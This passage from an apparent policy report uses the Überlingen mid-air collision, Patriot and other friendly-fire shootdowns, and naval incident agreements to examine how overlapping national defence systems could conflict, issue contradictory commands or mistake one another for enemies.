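China and Russia can already threaten satellites. China destroyed one of its own with a ground-launched weapon in 2007, and Russia did the same in 2021. Russia also keeps interceptors around Moscow, and China has tested interceptors against missiles in flight since 2010. If the United States puts weapons in orbit, China and Russia could therefore threaten them without having comparable missile defences, as the Office of Technology Assessment expected in 1988.

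In October 2026 Russia and Belarus told a United Nations committee that they opposed all weapons in space and wanted a binding treaty. Fakti.bg's *Missile race! Russia and Belarus reject weapons in space* reports that they named Golden Dome in their statement. They also supported a pledge by states not to be the first to put weapons in orbit. That pledge would rule out the American interceptors but not the ground-launched weapons that could attack them.

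Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting weapons. The Arms Control Association noted a possible change in China's position, because Xi did not repeat the usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before China joins any arms control. China and the United States had last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Washington had broken off its regular talks with Moscow after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

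### Whether the shields caused the arming

Governments buy missiles for many reasons, so an increase after a rival builds a shield is weak evidence that the shield caused it. Buying equipment that is useful only against a shield is stronger evidence. In the 1970s, Britain developed Chevaline, a system of decoys and other equipment to get its submarine missiles past the defences around Moscow. Britain spent about £1 billion on it, even though the ABM Treaty had limited those defences to 100 interceptors.

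Americans who supported SDI expected to react the same way. The Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* recommended answering a Soviet shield with decoys, more bombers and more cruise missiles. Another Heritage paper, *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System*, argued that Soviet countermeasures would be costly or risky and had little chance of success. The United States would presumably have faced some of the same problems, but Heritage still wanted it to respond.

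The number of weapons gives less support to the idea that missile defences cause arms races. Reagan's officials complained that the Soviets had kept building missiles after the 1972 treaty, even though it left them almost no American defence to overcome. Pentagon estimates in the 1985 study show Soviet production of intercontinental missiles falling from 250 in 1980 to 150 in 1983 and 100 in 1984, the first full year after Reagan's speech. These figures can't settle the matter, because new missiles take several years to develop. A Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, said in 1985 that his country would respond to American efforts in space with more offensive weapons as well as defences. But Gorbachev signed treaties in 1987 and 1991 that cut Soviet missiles, while American research on defences continued.

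Russia's behaviour after 2002 was similarly mixed. It had just agreed with the United States that each would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and the two agreed on a lower limit in 2010. But in 2018 Putin presented several unusual weapons, including a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and called them a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Putin had political reasons to blame Washington, but the designs partly support his claim, because Russia could already reach American cities with ordinary missiles and the torpedo avoids missile defences altogether.

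China's case is harder to judge because its arsenal has grown in size as well as variety. It has built hundreds of new missile silos and more than doubled its warheads since 2020. It might want these even if the United States had no missile defence, since accurate missiles could destroy a small arsenal in a first strike. In July 2026 China tested a missile from a submarine, another way of making its forces harder to destroy. Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador called criticism of the test an attack on "legitimate defense modernization". A weapon that China flew around the world in 2021 looks more like a response to missile defence, because it could have approached the United States from the south, away from most of its warning radars.

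Even if a shield did cause a rival to arm, arming may not have been a mistake. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether arming is the best way for a state to protect itself in its situation. If A's shield cuts B's retaliation from 100 warheads to 20, B has a sound reason to hide its missiles better or add decoys. Such countermeasures seem to be the most consistent reaction in the record. Rivals have repeatedly paid for them, even against small defences that worked poorly, but they haven't always built more weapons overall. No government has attacked another's missile defence out of fear of being disarmed, though none has yet faced a rival's working interceptors in orbit.

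## The Überlingen collision and conflicting commands from two safety systems

Shields could harm people without attacking one another if they gave somebody else conflicting commands, for example if A ordered a pilot to land and B ordered the same pilot to keep flying. Something similar happened near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. An air traffic controller ordered an airliner's crew to descend, and just as he finished speaking, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They kept descending and hit a cargo aircraft whose crew were obeying the same kind of system. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

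### How controllers and TCAS keep aircraft apart

Air traffic controllers follow aircraft on radar and tell crews by radio which course and altitude to fly. They try to resolve conflicts between flight paths minutes in advance. Where the two aircraft met, the rules required them to be at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or 7 nautical miles (about 13 kilometres) horizontally. The horizontal minimum was normally 5 nautical miles but rose to 7 when the control centre's radar was in a backup mode, as it was that night.

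The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a backup for when the controller fails to keep aircraft apart. It is carried on board and needs no ground equipment. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) account of the accident, explains how it works. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their identity and altitude. A computer then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, the crew hear a warning of nearby traffic when 48 seconds remain. If the danger persists at 35 seconds, they hear a command to climb or descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves, and the designers assumed they would start within five seconds.

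If both crews climbed, their aircraft would still be on a collision course, so the two TCAS units use their transponders to coordinate opposite manoeuvres. A unit that selects a climb sends a message ruling out a climb for the other aircraft. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address (a permanent identification number) changes its selection. The rule is arbitrary, but it works because every unit follows it.

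The controller on the ground has no part in this exchange. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, explained in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that TCAS equipment included a link for sending its commands to control centres, but nobody had activated it. A controller could learn of a TCAS manoeuvre only from the crew's radio report or from a change of altitude on the radar screen. Under international procedures, controllers were not to redirect an aircraft once its crew had reported such a manoeuvre, but a controller could still give a conflicting order in the seconds before the crew reported it.

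### The night of 1 July 2002

Germany had delegated control of the airspace around Überlingen to the Swiss centre in Zurich. Two controllers were on the night shift there, but one went to rest at about 21:15 (all times are in UTC, two hours behind local time). Managers had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller had one assistant, who was not qualified to direct aircraft.

Technicians were reorganising the centre's airspace sectors that night. They had switched the controller's radar to a backup mode that lacked the usual visual alert for aircraft on conflicting courses. At 21:23 they also disconnected the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone was faulty. The maintenance was therefore a common cause of failure in several protections.

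Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, criticised the BFU for saying little about how managers should assess the risks of such work beforehand. It also found that the Swiss authorities had missed chances to learn from two earlier near-collisions with similar features.

A Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona at the same altitude called Zurich control. The two planes were 64 nautical miles apart and converging at right angles, and the controller didn't notice the conflict. He was directing a delayed Airbus to the nearby Friedrichshafen airport, which he had to do from a second desk on a different frequency. He also tried seven times to telephone the airport.

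According to the BFU, the controller needed to order the Tupolev down by 21:33:49 to keep the two aircraft properly separated. He gave the order one minute later.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begin to descend; TCAS command to climb | TCAS command to descend, which the crew obey | Finishes giving the order |
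| 21:35:03 | | | Repeats the order |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS command to descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report their TCAS descent | Doesn't hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS command to climb faster | | Busy with the Airbus |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor, who was in charge, replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked whether they should descend. Only he commented when TCAS later commanded a faster climb.

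The crew didn't acknowledge the controller's first order, which the BFU attributed to this disagreement. The controller therefore repeated it more emphatically, which ended the discussion in favour of descending. The conflict between the two commands thus indirectly caused the controller to repeat one of them, despite knowing nothing new about the danger.

The controller then told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead and to their right, when it was to their left. Once his screen showed the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. The radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so he could not see the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. The Boeing's crew had reported it five seconds earlier, but the Airbus was calling on the other frequency at the same time. A conflict alarm had sounded in the control room at 21:35:00, but nobody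 there heard it.

### Whether either system alone would have prevented the collision

Eurocontrol specialists simulated the encounter for the BFU and found that the first TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Boeing would then have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above where the aircraft collided.

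The table gives rough vertical distances for other combinations. These are based on the Tupolev's actual descent and on the assumption that an aircraft obeying TCAS would have moved about 700 feet in the time available. An aircraft would move that far if its crew reacted after five seconds and then climbed or descended at the standard 1,500 feet a minute.

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends, as TCAS commanded |
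|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered | About 1,100 feet | Collision |
| Tupolev stays level | About 50 feet | About 700 feet |
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS commanded | About 700 feet | About 1,400 feet |

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the air traffic controller while the other followed its onboard collision avoidance system. Either system alone would have been enough to prevent the collision. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates would miss this danger, because that calculation covers only cases in which both fail to produce a usable command. Two systems that disagree also provide no majority to follow, and a third would have needed time to issue its own command.

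If the controller had acted a minute earlier, the aircraft would have been far enough apart that TCAS would not have issued any commands. If he had given no order, the Tupolev's crew would have had only the TCAS command and would probably have obeyed it. His late order was therefore probably worse than no order, although it would have prevented the collision if the aircraft had not had TCAS.

The commands conflicted partly by chance. TCAS normally avoids making aircraft cross each other's altitude, so it commands the higher one to climb. Both aircraft were nominally at 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb. If the Tupolev had been the lower one, TCAS would probably have commanded it to descend, as the controller did.

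A system's correction can also make the problem worse. After 14 seconds, TCAS commanded the Boeing's crew to descend faster because the danger had not passed. The crew obeyed, and the BFU found that this reduced the vertical distance between the aircraft. The Tupolev had started down more steeply and was by then slightly below the Boeing.

### Contradictory rules for the same encounter

The two crews could have received four different sets of instructions that night, depending on which authority they followed.

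| Source | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Descend | No new order |
| TCAS | Climb | Descend |
| German right-of-way rules | Keep course and speed | Give way |
| Russian national rules | Descend | Climb |

Under Russian rules, a pilot who saw another aircraft at the same altitude had to descend if it was on his left and climb if it was on his right. The accident happened in Germany, so German rules applied. The BFU thought right-of-way rules had no practical importance here, because neither crew could judge the other aircraft's path well enough in the dark. But the table shows how sensible rules can become dangerous if each party follows a different one.

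The manuals didn't settle which command took priority. The Tupolev's flight manual called obeying the controller one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. Elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS command. The heading of a table of correct responses to TCAS called them a recommendation. Once the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS had commanded a climb, no crew could have followed all of these instructions.

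The manufacturer's guide was also unclear. It described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller had priority, but it also told pilots not to delay or modify their response to a TCAS command. Flight International reported that the Tupolev manual, Russian regulations and the manufacturer's guidance all gave controllers' instructions precedence. The BFU instead read the guidance as contradictory.

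Some of the confusion came from documents published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common rules for aviation. One told pilots to use their best judgement in resolving a traffic conflict. Another warned them against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but in a volume mostly about technical specifications. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguity in ICAO's rules led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

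Training widened the difference. The Boeing's operator based its training programme on an FAA circular that told crews to respond to TCAS immediately. Both pilots had practised in a simulator, the captain again a week before the accident. Four of the five people in the Tupolev's cockpit had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no suitable simulator. TCAS was not compulsory inside Russia, and the airline reported that its pilots had never dealt with a real TCAS event.

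### The near-collision in Japan and the priority rule

A very similar conflict had occurred seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller in Tokyo received an alert that two Japan Air Lines aircraft, a climbing Boeing 747 and a DC-10 in level flight, were converging. The controller confused their flight numbers and ordered the 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then commanded a climb, but its crew kept descending. The DC-10's crew also descended, as its own TCAS had commanded.

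According to the FAA, the crews could see each other, and the 747's pilots dived underneath the DC-10 just before their paths crossed. The dive seriously injured seven passengers and two cabin attendants. The 747 was carrying more than 400 people.

Both crews in the 2001 near miss over Japan worked for Japan Airlines, so conflicting company manuals can't fully explain why one obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. A pilot who has already begun a manoeuvre on a human controller's instructions may be reluctant to reverse it when an automated voice commands the opposite. The two Überlingen crews differed in training, but the Tupolev's crew had also begun to descend before TCAS commanded a climb.

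A few weeks after the Überlingen collision, Japanese investigators issued recommendations they had been preparing for months, asking ICAO to stress the need to obey TCAS. On 1 October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to give TCAS commands priority over controllers' orders. ICAO's council adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, and they took effect on 27 November, almost seventeen months after the collision.

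Pilots should now follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts the controller, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Putting TCAS first makes sense because it recalculates the danger every second, while the Zurich controller's radar picture was up to 12 seconds old. It also coordinates both aircraft, whereas the controller had given an order to only one. The BFU added that TCAS intervenes only when other methods have failed, and that in the last seconds a pilot has no better information on which to overrule it.

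A rule that crews always follow the controller over TCAS would also have prevented the Überlingen collision, since the Boeing would have stayed at its assigned altitude. In that encounter, it mattered more that both crews followed the same rule than which rule they followed. But a controller-first rule would leave TCAS unable to correct a controller's mistake, such as the one in Tokyo.

TCAS commands do not always take priority. The Tupolev manual ranked warnings of approaching ground above them, and the FAA circular allowed a crew to disregard a command that would endanger the flight. German guidance from before the accident allowed a crew to decline a TCAS command if they had clearly identified the other aircraft and saw no need to change course. But they were never to do the opposite of what it commanded, because TCAS might be coordinating the other aircraft's manoeuvre. The Tupolev would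 also have avoided the collision by staying level.

### A second control centre that could not intervene

Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, were also watching the two aircraft. Their conflict alarm went off at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision and 25 seconds before Zurich's last chance to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, starting at 21:33:36, but couldn't get through.

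Zurich's main telephone line was working again from 21:34:37. Karlsruhe called three more times before the collision, but the controller didn't answer. By then he was trying to separate the two aircraft, and nobody had told him the line was back in service.

Karlsruhe's controllers could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but they did not try because the rules required them to consult the responsible centre before acting outside their own area. The BFU defended this decision because it thought a broadcast would have confused everyone involved and very probably would not have prevented the collision, especially since nobody knew whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

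It is difficult to let overlapping defences correct one another's mistakes without also letting them conflict. Karlsruhe detected the danger in time, but the rule that prevented two centres from giving conflicting orders also kept it from acting when Zurich did not reply. If the rule had allowed Karlsruhe to take over after, say, 20 seconds without a reply, Karlsruhe could have spoken to the crews before 21:34. But it would also have had to reach them on the right frequency, and Zurich's controller might have noticed the conflict and given the opposite order at the same moment.

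A takeover rule for shields would therefore need a clear signal that control had passed. If B's government lost contact with its shield, C's shield might take over protecting the laboratory, and B's shield would have to wait for permission before resuming. An attacker could then put C in charge by jamming B's communications.

### Changes to TCAS and remaining mistakes

ICAO's priority rule covered what pilots should do, but engineers also had to consider the effects of one crew disobeying. Both aircraft carried version 7 of TCAS, which could reverse a command during an encounter, for example from descend to climb, but only under strict conditions. One was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending almost together, so they never met the conditions.

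The designers had kept the conditions for reversing a command strict because frequent reversals would make pilots distrust the system. Before the accident, engineers had developed a change that relaxed those conditions for cases like this one, in which both aircraft were descending. Eurocontrol calculated that the change would have reversed the commands and kept the aircraft apart, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed the new command. Version 7.1, published in June 2008, six years after the collision, included the change.

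Version 7.1 also replaced the confusing command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old command was meant to make crews climb or descend more slowly, but pilots occasionally did the opposite. A priority rule could not have prevented these mistakes, because the pilots were not choosing to obey someone else.

Pilots still needed reminding of the rule after it was adopted. In June 2008 the FAA issued new guidance titled "Fly the RA", with Überlingen as its example (an RA, or resolution advisory, is a TCAS command to manoeuvre). In 2004 the BFU had asked ICAO for audits and other measures to make all TCAS users respond consistently. To know whether a priority rule works, a regulator has to measure what pilots do in real encounters as well as check whether airlines have put the rule in their manuals.

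The BFU also recommended in 2004 that TCAS commands appear on controllers' screens. This might just have stopped the Zurich controller from repeating his order. His radar picture updated at 21:35:12 and 21:35:24, which suggests a 12-second cycle and a previous update at 21:35:00. If the TCAS commands of 21:34:56 had appeared then, he would have had about three seconds to read them before he spoke again. They would still have appeared too late to prevent his first order. A faster link could have given him slightly longer, but a controller who could see a TCAS manoeuvre would also have to resist trying to improve on it.

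Engineers have developed a successor to TCAS called ACAS X. They have a computer calculate in advance which command best balances collision risk against needless alerts, rather than writing all the rules for choosing a manoeuvre by hand. Aircraft with ACAS X will fly alongside aircraft that still have TCAS, so the two systems must exchange compatible messages. Shields would have the same problem whenever one controller upgraded before the others, and would need a coordination method that still worked when their decision software differed.

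### How far the comparison with shields holds

The Zurich controller and both crews wanted the aircraft to miss each other. The two TCAS units were the same model from the same manufacturer, and neither sent the other false information. The controller and crews therefore only needed to agree on how to avoid a collision. If A and B shared the goal of keeping a civilian aircraft away from an attack, a priority rule could also help them.

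The rule would be less useful for settling a dispute about who was attacking. A rogue shield could announce that its interceptors would turn left, then turn them right. It could also abuse its place in the order of priority, for example by ordering an honest shield to hold its fire. TCAS has some protection against faulty equipment, but its designers didn't have to assume that the other aircraft was trying to cause a collision.

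Deciding which shield takes priority would also be harder. TCAS takes priority over air traffic control because it acts later and has fresher information, while two shields over the same region may act at the same time on equally good information. Their controllers could agree that pilots must obey the shield of the state they are flying over. The pilot of an aircraft taking off beside the laboratory would then obey B. But if the laboratory was making a weapon and the aircraft was carrying it away, B could order the pilot to keep flying, and A would have to let the aircraft go.

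Aviation also has an organisation that can write one rule for everybody, yet this rule still took almost seventeen months to come into effect. Airlines had a strong reason to accept it, because following a different rule would endanger their own passengers. A, B and C could negotiate a similar agreement, but A's government would be giving B's shield authority over events that might threaten A's survival.

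The airspace where the accident happened offers some precedent for this. Germany had let Swiss controllers direct aircraft over German territory because that made traffic along the border easier to manage. The two countries were at peace, and Germany was not relying on the Swiss to defend it. Germany could have taken the airspace back if their interests had diverged, but it could not have recovered a city that another government's shield had failed to defend.

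## Air defences that share a sky

Unlike the systems at Überlingen, which could only tell pilots what to do, air-defence units can fire, sometimes with about a minute to decide. Units from several services or countries may cover the same sky, and they have repeatedly shot down aircraft from their own side. These accidents are the closest real events to one defence system attacking another by mistake, although the forces involved usually shared an enemy and often a commander.

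### How defenders recognise a friend

Air defences recognise friendly aircraft mainly through identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar sends a coded signal and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. Some modes use a plain number that an enemy could copy, while the encrypted Mode 4 is much harder to fake. A correct Mode 4 reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. But a friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is broken or switched off, or because it and the radar have different codes loaded, so a missing reply is only weak evidence of an enemy.

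Commanders also give aircraft fixed routes, heights and speeds. Over Iraq in 2003, where more than 1,000 aircraft flew each day, pilots followed what UPI (2003) called "airborne highways". These corridors fail if their planners don't know where the missile batteries are, or if a damaged aircraft can't keep to its route.

Software can also classify an object by its speed and path. A missile diving at a radar usually looks different from a jet on patrol, but a jet descending towards a nearby airfield may briefly resemble the missile. If time allows, a fighter pilot can fly close enough to identify the object by sight.

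A friendly aircraft is usually in danger only when several of these methods fail together. To use invented figures, suppose that one flight in 100 has a silent transponder and one in 200 at some point follows a path like a missile's. If the two are unrelated, both happen on one flight in 20,000. A large air force flies often enough that it should expect such accidents even if each safeguard nearly always works.

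### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general assignment to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the failures behind this:

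- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit display might not have shown.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its software used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and didn't see the wider air picture.
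- The people who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The British board of inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, and so both modes, those codes might not have saved the aircraft. Waiting probably would have saved it, because the firing crew had about a minute and the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

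Everyone involved seems to have followed the rules. The Tornado's crew kept to the published speeds and heights. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). As at Überlingen, part of the danger came from incompatible rules.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that one battery mistook the jet for a ballistic missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting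 the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered two missiles fired.

A rule requiring two units to agree would not have saved White, because three units agreed. They used the same kind of equipment, had similar training and heard one another's conclusions, so their errors were not independent.

Theodore Postol, a physicist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, pointed out that Iraq's air force was grounded, so the Patriots had no reason to fire at any aeroplane. But both crews thought they were firing at missiles, so a ban on shooting at aeroplanes would not have stopped them.

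The Army had reason to expect the mistake. Hawley reviewed the shootdowns for the Army's research laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the developers had not fully corrected this and the training didn't cover it. Crews learned to react fast and trust the system. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), their skill at tracking aircraft had also faded after twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

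### How often it happens

These two shootdowns look rare compared with the number of coalition flights, but common compared with the number of times Patriot units fired. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriots shot down about one flight in 20,000. Hawley counted 11 occasions on which American Patriot units fired, nine at Iraqi missiles and two at friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%.

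Both figures are right, because friendly flights outnumbered Iraqi missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the crews had made the same two mistakes, the error rate would have been about 0.2%. The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions of 2003. Shields would probably face similar conditions, since attacks with engineered viruses or drone swarms should be far rarer than harmless flights.

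Nobody has published even these numbers for most accidents of this kind. An inquiry begins because somebody has died, and it doesn't count the times a crew nearly fired but held back. Accident reports can therefore show how defenders come to shoot each other, but not how often. The relevant number for shields would be how often one comes within range of another, and no air force has counted anything quite like that.

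The problem has continued despite attempts to fix it. The Defense Science Board asked for better identification and more human control over firing. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both airmen ejected. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another American jet.

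TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators found the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment wasn't working properly and the sailors on watch didn't know it. They also found that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending. A Navy officer said the IFF fault extended well beyond cruisers, so other ships could have made the same mistake on the same night. The investigators still blamed the captain, because the information available to him, taken together, should have stopped him from firing.

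### An F-16 and a Patriot battery

On 24 March 2003, the day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 was looking for Iraqi air defences south of Najaf when the radar of an American Patriot battery locked on to it. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon that another Patriot crew had wrongly feared the night before. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

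The Defense Science Board says only that the aircraft's crew mistook the battery for an enemy system. It is less certain that the battery had also identified the jet as hostile. In the Los Angeles Times' account, the battery had locked on in preparation for firing and the pilot fired first, which would mean that two allied defenders were each treating the other as hostile. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, says instead that the battery's crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, and that the software apparently recognised the jet's IFF signal, in which case the pilot was in no danger from the battery.

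He could not have known this, because a radar lock looks the same from the cockpit whether or not a missile will follow. In a passage quoted by The National Interest's *Fact*, the analyst Benjamin Lambeth reported that other pilots had already had to dodge, release radar-confusing foil and call for help to make Patriot batteries break off. Those pilots learned that the radar was friendly by asking, which takes time that a pilot under attack may not have.

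Overlapping shields would have this problem every day, since they can check one another only by tracking one another. Using separate radars for watching and for guiding weapons might help. A's government could then treat the watching radar as routine and the guidance radar as a warning. This would work only if B's interceptors couldn't use data from the watching radar, and A would have to trust B on that or inspect the equipment.

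### Two pilots and two helicopters

In the worst of these accidents, on 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where American forces were enforcing a no-fly zone. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) records that all 26 people on board died. Carroll used the accident as his example of socially coupled checks. Haste can't explain it, because the helicopters posed no immediate danger to the jets and the pilots had several minutes.

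The helicopters were sending the wrong Mode 1 code for the zone, and according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, controllers aboard an American radar plane did not tell the crews. The lead fighter pilot, Eric Wickson, also tried to identify the helicopters using Mode 4, without success. By then the radar plane was picking up the helicopters' replies from the location he had reported, but The National Interest's *Tragedy* says the controllers did not tell him.

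Wickson flew past at about 450 knots, some 1,000 feet to one side, and reported two Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq used. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman also flew past and answered that he saw two. Wickson took this as confirmation and ordered the attack. The wingman later told investigators that he had not recognised the type himself and had relied on Wickson's identification.

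The wingman's second look therefore added almost nothing except confidence. This resembles the shirking that Sagan expected among guards. The wingman did make the pass, but he had heard the word "Hinds" before he looked. If he had been required to describe the helicopters first, the two accounts might have differed. For the same reason, C's software should classify A's interceptors and record the result before it receives B's classification.

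### Defenders under different governments

All of those forces were on one side, and most were American. Two other cases involve defences that answered to different governments.

On 17 September 2018, Israeli jets attacked targets near Latakia, on the Syrian coast. Syrian crews fired back with old Soviet-made missiles, and one destroyed a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane that was returning to a nearby Russian base. All 15 people on board died. Russia was Syria's ally and had a hotline with Israel to prevent clashes.

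Israel had used the hotline. Russian officials said the warning came less than a minute before the attack and named the wrong part of Syria, and that the Israeli jets then used the larger plane as cover. Israel denied this. It said its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when Syria fired the fatal missile, and it blamed the Syrian crews for shooting indiscriminately.

On either account, the hotline did not reach the Syrian crews who fired. To act on the warning, Russia would have had to pass it on to them or move its own plane within a minute. Independently controlled defences would need a direct line between every pair of controllers. A single shared channel would be simpler, but Israel could hardly have told Syria that an attack was coming.

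A week later Russia's defence minister said that Russia would give Syria newer missiles and equip Syrian command posts to identify Russian aircraft, which Syrian crews presumably could not do reliably before. Allies have a reason to withhold such equipment, because an enemy who obtained it could learn to pose as a friend. Russia's response also strengthened Syria against Israel, although a Syrian crew had fired the missile. An accident between other defence systems could similarly lead to more arming, even if everyone accepted that it was an accident.

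The second case occurred in March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six airmen ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

It is less clear which weapon shot down the F-15Es. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* reports that early assessments pointed to a single Kuwaiti fighter that fired three missiles. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* describes a Patriot as more likely, but the damage seems to fit small missiles fired from behind. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US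 F-15s*, a former pilot says that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that flying without IFF is not by itself a reason to attack an aircraft.

The Kuwaitis were tense because an Iranian drone had just hit an American operations centre in a Kuwaiti port and killed six soldiers. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that investigators were checking whether the F-15s' IFF had worked, whether Kuwait knew their planned routes and whether the two forces could talk to each other. Jamming may also have interfered.

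The United States publicly thanked Kuwait's forces after losing three aircraft to them. It could do so because it had no reason to think Kuwait wanted to attack it. If B's shield had destroyed three of A's interceptors over the laboratory, A's government would have had to decide quickly whether that was a mistake or the start of a war.

### Agreements that keep forces apart

To avoid such moments, rival forces can agree to restrict behaviour that looks like an attack, or to give each side a way to explain itself. Unlike aviation's priority rule, these agreements don't settle whose command a third party must obey.

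In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and some collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, both navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and to give notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Soviet negotiators had wanted a minimum distance between ships, but the agreement set none, so the ships could keep watching each other closely. The agreement also didn't limit the number of ships, so neither side gave up any strength by signing.

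Meetings under the agreement continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, though nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the agreement. It could not restrain a government that wanted an incident. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed. In 2016, when the agreement was still in force, Russian jets made mock attack runs very close to an American destroyer in the Baltic.

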